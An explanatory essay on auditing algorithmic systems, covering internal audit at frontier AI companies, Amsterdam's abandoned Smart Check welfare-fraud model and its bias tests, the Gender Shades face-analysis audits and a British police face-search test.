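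Another problem with model cards is that they don't cover the larger products companies usually build models into. The smile detector's card would not show whether the photo booth asks for permission before using the detector. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) therefore argues for system cards, which also cover the product around the model and its security.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires much more of companies that sign it and develop the general-purpose AI models with the most serious potential risks. They must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market, redacted only where national security laws require it. They must update the report if a serious incident or a change in the model undermines their safety argument. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months,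 with some exceptions. Each update must explain what changed and why. The public may get only a summary, so a regulator will often have better evidence than an independent auditor.

### Do insiders find harms earlier?

Raji and colleagues argue that outside auditors usually examine a product after launch, when it may already have harmed people, and can often see only its outputs. Insiders can examine the training data and earlier versions of the model, question the engineers and recommend changes before anyone uses the product.

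The paper supports this with reasoning and examples from other industries, not with real AI audits. Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm is better evidence, because an internal review found discrimination that outsiders had little chance of seeing. But outside researchers discovered how poorly Microsoft's speech recognition worked for some Black speakers after the company's own tests had failed to reveal it. Insiders can therefore find faults early, but access alone does not ensure that they check for the right ones.

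Outsiders can also test a model before launch if the company lets them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned the research organisation METR to evaluate their models. Much of the insiders' advantage therefore comes from access, which a company can give to other people. But employees can also follow a product through months of meetings and design changes, and the company may trust them with secrets it would not share with outsiders.

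An audit done only before launch will miss some harms, because people use software in ways its designers did not expect, and the data it processes in use may differ from its training data. Raji and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep testing products after release.

Internal audits are also hard to evaluate because their findings rarely become public. Outsiders may expose faults that internal auditors missed without hearing about the ones the auditors fixed.

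### Auditors who depend on their employer

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit and find it hard to stay objective. They warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They propose a fixed procedure and attention to the auditors' own biases, but neither protects an auditor's job.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, and both left the company in disputed circumstances. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a research paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru asked who had reviewed that paper and how they had reached their decision, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google would not meet these and other conditions. Google refused and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she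 had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at equally short notice.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said an internal review had found several breaches of its conduct and security rules, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, and linked the dismissal to her efforts to raise concerns about it and about race and gender inequality at the company.

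Both sides of the dispute with Gebru agree that Google decided whether its employees could publish the research paper. An internal auditor whose findings embarrassed the company would depend on the same kind of managers, and SMACTR has no rule about who may dismiss an auditor or what happens if managers reject a finding. Because the dispute was over a research paper, it does not show that Google suppressed a product audit, and it is unclear from public accounts whether either departure was justified.

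### A team that reports to the board

Schuett's proposal addresses this dependence by changing whom the auditors report to. Schuett uses "internal audit" as banks and listed companies do, to mean a permanent team that checks how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board of directors. This team would examine the company's whole system for controlling risk, rather than a single product as a SMACTR audit does.

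The proposal uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The people who build and sell a product are responsible for managing its risks, and risk specialists help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups but take no part in running the business. Non-executive directors need this separate check because they work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may leave out bad news. If a chief risk officer told the board that a new model was safe enough to release, the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that assessment.

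At a frontier AI company, the auditors could check whether staff had failed to test for some dangerous ability or had played down a worrying result. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, the policy in which it promises to take certain precautions as its models become more capable. Some frameworks include a promise to pause development if safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview the people involved, read documents and receive confidential reports from employees who fear retaliation.

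Schuett acknowledges that this would slow companies down, perhaps delaying a release by weeks or months. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, even those who report to the board, so Schuett also wants external auditors and eventually regulation. Studies in other industries have found that internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and none of the studies examined a frontier AI company.

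*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) worked out more of the practical details. An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities but goes out of date quickly, as users find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of security and monitoring systems last longer, and audits of who makes decisions last longest. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year could release three between audits. It suggests auditing different subjects on different schedules and having a senior auditor inside the company bring in outside specialists. Staff could then keep the most sensitive information in-house while the outsiders add some independence.

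### Signs of adoption

When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI company appeared to have such a team, judging by public information. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on criteria that included internal audit. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on that criterion, meaning that their frameworks give internal auditors no role. These companies may still employ auditors for their accounts, or have them examine AI without saying so. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it was unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedures. Anthropic scored 25%, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 10%.

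The EU code requires signatories to make someone responsible for telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company manages serious risks adequately. A company can meet this requirement by appointing a head of internal audit with a supporting team, which is close to Schuett's proposal. The code also allows an equivalent arrangement and lets smaller companies use a simpler one.

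The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. It urged Google DeepMind to introduce an independent audit and appoint an executive risk officer. It also said it was unclear which internal body could stop a launch unless the company's executives agreed.

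OpenAI has started to build an internal audit team, according to its job advertisements. The advertisement for a *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes a function that the company is creating "from the ground up". The person hired would examine security, data and AI risks, including how the company governs its models, and help with reporting to executives, regulators and the board. The *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* would cover finance and legal compliance. Both jobs are in the finance department, and neither advertisement mentions checking the company's tests for dangerous abilities. The advertisements promise independence, but do not say whether the board or the executives would appoint the head of the team, set its budget or be able to dismiss an auditor.

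## Amsterdam: a welfare-fraud model built to the recommended safeguards

Internal checks usually stay private, but the city of Amsterdam released detailed records on Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. City staff began designing it in 2019, tried it on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the case with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished, reports that the city followed almost every recommendation for ethical AI and still ended up with a biased model that was no better than its caseworkers.

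*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use. Amsterdam gave the journalists rare access to several versions of its model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

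Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### What the city built

A caseworker reads each application for welfare in Amsterdam and sends suspicious ones to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and applicants may wait longer for their money during an investigation.

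Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find serious errors in a larger share of its investigations. It estimated that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people can end up in debt because they have to pay back any excess welfare they receive.

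The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score for each application from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine" as its first safeguard. This type of model adds up separate contributions from individual features, and sometimes from pairs of features, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The designers also left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postal codes.

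A model can treat nationalities differently even when nationality is left out, because other features may be more common in one group than another. The past investigations could also reflect caseworkers' prejudices, and the city admitted that its staff had needed subjective judgement to label a case "investigation-worthy". The city therefore tested the model's results for bias.

### Which errors should be equal?

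Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged, out of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

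The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly across groups. It thought that using the false discovery rate would mean focusing too narrowly on efficiency.

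This choice can hide a disparity. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data did not need investigating. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, the model would have passed the city's test. But the false positive rate would have been 34% (13.70/40.3) for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch people with nothing to investigate would still have faced a higher risk of investigation.

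In 2022 the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction. They wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

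### Reweighting the old cases

The team knew the project would be cancelled unless they could correct the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others when the model is trained.

Suppose, for example, that the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom warrant investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom do. The team counts each of those 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 non-Western cases as about 0.83, so each group has a weighted total of 50. It adjusts the remaining cases the other way, which also brings them to 50 in each group. After this weighting, nationality no longer helps to predict who needs investigating, so the model gains less from any feature that merely stands in for nationality.

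Amsterdam changed the weights in these directions, and the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the new model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could continue "because it was fair."

But the team had corrected only for nationality. The model was still as likely as before to flag men wrongly, and the gap between nationalities in the false discovery rate had grown. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown too. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

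Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also pointed out that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. A study done at the City of Amsterdam in 2020 had already found that formulas meant to make algorithms fairer do not always work, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* from CBS, the Dutch statistics office.

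### Consultants approved and welfare recipients objected

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. Staff also completed impact assessments on data protection and human rights. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic and was better than staff at choosing cases. Both claims were still there in September 2025, two years after the pilot, under the status "out of use".

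The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, disagreed. City staff first presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, before the city had results from its first bias test, the Council advised it to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account of the project on the city's research website, records three objections:

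- The model used features such as year of birth, and the Council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud.
- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data in this way was disproportionate.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The team responded by removing age and some other features, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. These changes improved the model but did not answer the other two objections. The city scored all of the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot, of which about 48 would have been fraudulent if the 3% figure is right. The elected city council had little chance to exercise democratic control either, because it heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it.

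De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have approved the model, and said there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. But the complaint about proportionality was reasoned, and making the model fairer would not have resolved it.

### The pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

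In the city's more favourable account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is better supported because they published their code and the totals for each group, while the city's account gives no figures. In both versions, the city could not rule out discrimination.

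De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 De Zwart formally advised the city to stop. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs on the city executive, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The elected council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though the cost of its own staff's work was hard to estimate.

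Rotterdam took much less care with an earlier model. From 2017 to 2021, the city gave welfare recipients risk scores and investigated those with the highest scores, according to the web page *rotterdam risk score*. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED later obtained the model and its training data, and found that it was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, whereas Amsterdam's tests gave its officials a reason to stop.

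### Why the correction failed on new applicants

The failure came partly from the training data. More than half of the past cases used for training were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on that data will overestimate how many new applicants are worth investigating.

As a rough illustration, suppose that half of the training cases needed investigating, and that a score of 0.56 correctly meant a 56% chance that a case did. If only 7% of new applications need investigating, an application with the same features has only about a 9% chance of needing it. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

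A low threshold explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why it now made more mistakes about Dutch applicants and women. Lighthouse Reports did not find the cause. One possibility is that reweighting balances a model's errors only for the mix of people in the old records. The invented figures below show how the errors can become unbalanced when that mix changes. They assume a reweighted model that makes two kinds of mistake, one about people with many past addresses and one about people with unusual savings.

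| Wrongly flagged per 100 applicants | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases: because of addresses | 4 | 8 |
| Old cases: because of savings | 8 | 4 |
| **Old cases: total** | **12** | **12** |
| New applicants: because of addresses | 4 | 8 |
| New applicants: because of savings | 16 | 8 |
| **New applicants: total** | **20** | **16** |

The model is the same in both periods, but unusual savings have become twice as common among honest applicants in both groups, perhaps because the economy changed. This alone makes the model wrongly flag Western applicants 25% more often, even though it treated the groups equally on the old cases. The team could discover this only by testing the model on new people.

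The outcomes may also have been unreliable. The training records covered people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, and someone had to judge whether each flag was a mistake. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other groups, and the model did the same in the pilot. This could be a coincidence, or investigators may have judged some groups' applications more leniently than others'.

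The gap could also be due to chance, because the pilot was small. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 88 wrongly flagged women and 72 wrongly flagged men. A difference at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of applicants, the same 22% gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. The city therefore needed to decide beforehand how many cases it would take to distinguish real bias from chance.

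### Should the city have tested the model or refused it?

Amsterdam's process arguably worked. The city measured bias before and during the pilot, found that the model had failed and stopped using it before it could affect many more people. A city that skipped these tests, as Rotterdam did, might have kept such a model for years. But the tests alone did not stop the project. The team wanted to continue, and a politician had to decide that the remaining doubt was unacceptable.

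Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. If the choice is between a biased model and biased caseworkers, it makes sense to keep improving whichever is easier to measure and correct.

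De Zwart and the Participation Council did not accept that choice. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated and said the Council had always pointed this out. Recipients wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of them. On this view, even an unbiased model would have been wrong, because it would have put everyone who applied for help under suspicion to find a few cases of fraud.

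Courts can also reject a system on such grounds, as a court in The Hague did in February 2020 with SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the law behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. The court did not forbid every such system, but its reasoning depended on whether the intrusion was justified, which a comparison of error rates cannot establish.

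The case for refusal is strongest if needless investigations are a small problem that the city could reduce in other ways. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations found nothing wrong, which weakens that case. A model that halved the number of such investigations would have spared many applicants stress, and the city could not know whether Smart Check would do so without trying it. But before spending four years on the model, the city could have debated whether the aim justified scoring every applicant. The Participation Council had made that argument by March 2022, and the city could have answered it without a pilot.

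Amsterdam's court of audit, which reviews the city's policies, also wanted politicians to decide sooner. It found that the city's executive had left others to make hard decisions about whether to use certain algorithms, even though these were political choices, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a report on privacy compliance in the ten largest Dutch municipalities. The executive replied in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023) that a ban on algorithms would be undesirable and unnecessary, but agreed that it should approve high-risk ones itself.

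The city also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. A 2024 letter to the elected council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks reveal how often errors occur among people nobody suspected, which neither the old investigation records nor Smart Check's flags could show.

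## Face analysis: outside researchers test commercial products, then test them again

Companies that sold face software in the 2010s rarely measured their products' bias and published the results, as Amsterdam did with its model, so outsiders tested the products instead. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told a committee of the US Congress that she began working on the subject after face software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*). In 2017 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three products that label a face as male or female. Using only black-box access, they compared the products' answers for a set of photographs with labels they had assigned themselves.

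Labelling a face in this way is called face analysis. Face recognition instead matches a face to a particular person, as when police search a database of photographs.

### Building the photo set

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked two photo sets that researchers already used, IJB-A and Adience. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4% and 7.4%, so a product could fail badly on them and still get a high overall score.

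Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high proportion of women, and most people in the African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones. Members of parliament are also public figures, and government websites offered their photographs under permissive licences. The finished set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

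Buolamwini and Gebru sorted people by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of appearances. They and a third person labelled each portrait on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk, and a surgical dermatologist settled the final labels. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, partly because anyone judging skin from a photograph can easily be off by one type. The scale is crude for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white.

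The researchers assigned gender labels based on names, titles and appearance. They used only two categories because the products did, so the audit could not show how the products classified transgender people.

### How an average hid the errors

The three products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini and Gebru included a Chinese product because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each tended to work better on people from their own region. The companies' documentation gave no results on existing tests of gender labelling. The table shows the share of each group that each product mislabelled in April and May 2017.

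| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

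Microsoft could have advertised its product as almost 94% accurate, although it was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five. The overall error rate is an average of the four groups' rates, weighted by their size:

(0.213 × 20.8%) + (0.250 × 6.0%) + (0.233 × 1.7%) + (0.303 × 0.0%) = 6.3%

The overall error rate therefore depends on who is in the photo set. With Adience's mix of people and the same error rate for each of the four groups, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been only 2.7%.

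The figures for Face++ show why Buolamwini and Gebru split the results by skin type and gender together. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of people with darker skin, but nearly all of those people were women. It was wrong about 0.7% of darker-skinned men, a slightly lower rate than for lighter-skinned men. The 16.5% figure alone could suggest that it worked poorly for darker-skinned men too.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poorer photographs could explain the gaps, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution than the African ones. They looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good, consistent portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but the result makes it unlikely that photo quality was the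 main cause. It does not establish that skin colour was the cause, because the products may have been trained on too few examples of certain face shapes, or of the ways women in some countries present themselves.

### Testing the companies again

Naming the companies put pressure on them, because customers and journalists could compare their products. In August 2018, about six months after *Gender Shades* appeared, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who was later first author on the SMACTR paper, ran the same test again. Their 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to no more than about 17% for any of the companies. Overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

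Buolamwini and Raji also tested two companies not named in the first audit. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%.

This comparison is fairly good evidence that the audit mattered, because if the whole field had simply been getting better, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing after the audit.

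But the commentary also points out that the study does not prove that the audit caused the improvements. Buolamwini and Raji had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by almost 19 points without any such publicity, slightly more than the rate of the least improved of the named companies. Testing all five companies in both years would have made a much stronger comparison, although five is still a small number and nobody assigned the publicity at random.

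The large gains for darker-skinned women are also weaker evidence than they seem. The audit had drawn attention to this group, but the products also had the most room to improve there. Microsoft had made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so it could not have improved its results for them. The audit gave the companies technical information as well as bad publicity, so they might have fixed the same fault after a private warning.

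### Amazon's objections

Amazon, named for the first time, disputed the results. Matt Wood, who was in charge of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made the company's case in a January 2019 blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood's main objection was that the researchers had tested face analysis but drawn conclusions about face recognition. Amazon Rekognition, the company's image-analysis service, offers the two as separate features, with different technology and training data. Twenty-six researchers answered Amazon in an open letter, including Yoshua Bengio, a recent Turing Award winner, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, according to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*. They wrote that bias in one system is "cause for concern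 in the other", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Buolamwini added that police could use gender labels to narrow a search.

Wood was right that an error rate for gender labels does not measure how often police would match the wrong person. But a company that sells gender labelling should expect people to test it, and a large gap in error rates between groups is a good reason to test recognition too.

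Wood also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold, the score below which a user ignores the software's answer. As in its dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon pointed to its advice to accept only matches with 99% confidence. But Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported that a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, had told the news site Gizmodo that it did not set a threshold. The office later said that it treated matches only as leads and that officers made the decisions. Buolamwini noted that software can also give a wrong answer with high confidence.

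Another objection was that the researchers had tested an old version. Amazon had made major improvements in November 2018, three months after the test. The audit's results may therefore not apply to the newer product, but the researchers had tested what was on sale at the time. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version.

Wood reported that Amazon had tested the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini replied that outsiders could not assess this result without knowing more about the photographs. A test sorted by ethnicity could also miss a problem with the darkest skin, since people in one ethnic group can have very different skin types.

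Amazon had also compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99% confidence. Wood did not say how many true matches the software missed at that setting. A strict enough threshold will eliminate false matches from almost any system, because at the extreme it rejects every match, true or false.

### Better at the test, or better at faces?

The 2018 test reused the portraits from the first test, which the researchers had made available for download. A company could have trained its product on those portraits or similar ones. The product might then do well on politicians who face the camera in good light and still fail on people in dim or blurred pictures. The 2018 test could not distinguish this from a general improvement. Microsoft described broader changes to its training data, which suggests that its improvement was real, but this is the company's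 own account.

A company might also fix only the task the auditors chose. The tests covered only gender labelling, which all three companies sold alongside other face-analysis features and which Microsoft later withdrew.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares algorithms that estimate a person's age from a photograph. According to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026), the algorithms' ranking changes with the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the age threshold that matters to the user.

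An auditor can make it harder for companies to prepare for a test by using new photographs each time and keeping them secret. But this means collecting more faces, and people cannot change their faces if the data leak. Raji, Buolamwini and colleagues (2020) warn in *Saving Face* that well-intentioned audits of face products can harm the people they are supposed to protect. To measure errors in a small group, an auditor needs many photographs of its members, labelled with sensitive details such as ethnicity. Using portraits of politicians reduces the privacy risk, because the people in them are already public figures, but these portraits do not look much like pictures from a security camera.

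More accurate software can also do harm. In her testimony, Buolamwini warned that software able to judge skin type could help police profile people. She asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until there were rules for it. This went much further than asking companies to equalise their error rates.

### A British test of police face search

Official bodies now test face recognition itself. British police can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The software returns a list of similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigator check. The Home Office bought the software from the company Cognitec and commissioned the National Physical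 Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test it.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets. Testers added one picture of each volunteer to about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 other people, evenly divided by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. NPL mentions informed consent only for the volunteers.

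The testers then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, and the software ranked the right photograph first in all but three. They ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so every face the software returned was a mistake. The table shows how often this second set of searches returned at least one face with a similarity score above 0.8.

| Person in the search picture | Searches with a false match |
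|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Of 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database, about 99 would produce false matches, compared with fewer than one for white people. As in *Gender Shades*, the average for Black people hid a very large difference between men and women. The testers used about ten pictures of each person, so a few volunteers who closely resembled somebody in the database could account for many of the false matches, but NPL judged the differences statistically significant. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike.

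A false match could lead police to wrongly investigate someone in the custody database. The Home Office said that checks by trained staff reduced this risk and that the bias appeared only "in a limited set of circumstances". It had also bought a new algorithm, which it said police could use at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned to try the algorithm in police work in early 2026, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

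Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had earlier lobbied successfully to use the biased system, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office learned the results before the regulator and the public because it had commissioned the test, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru could publish theirs without a client's permission.

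Police in London also use live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, gives a false positive rate of 0.0003% for the Metropolitan Police's system in 2024–25, when 10 of its 2,077 alerts were wrong. That rate is very low, but ten errors are too few to show whether the system treats different groups equally.

### When measures of fairness disagree

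NIST regularly tests face recognition software from many companies. Its 1:1 test measures how well the software can tell whether two photographs show the same person, and its 1:N test measures how well it can find a person in a large collection. The companies' accuracy on the 1:N test was converging by August 2026, according to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026). But differences between demographic groups persisted in the 1:1 results a month later, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

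In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to the search test to reach a minimum accuracy on the 1:1 test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). A minimum for overall accuracy would keep out poor products but would not by itself limit the gap in accuracy between groups.

Anyone setting a limit on that gap would have to choose a measure. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single measure of fairness can reliably assess bias in face recognition. In the British test, for example, false matches disappeared for every group when NPL raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, so the software was fair by that measure. But at 0.9 it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.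 A missed match benefits a guilty person, but police also use the system to identify missing or dead people, and at that setting they would fail more often when the person was Black.

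## Facebook advertising: from outside experiments to a court-supervised correction

The researchers who audited face software could test every product on the same photographs and compare the results. Facebook's advertising system is harder to examine from outside because it chooses who sees each ad, and the results appear on millions of private screens. In 2019 a group of researchers got around this by buying ads themselves. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed in a court-approved settlement to change how it delivers housing ads.

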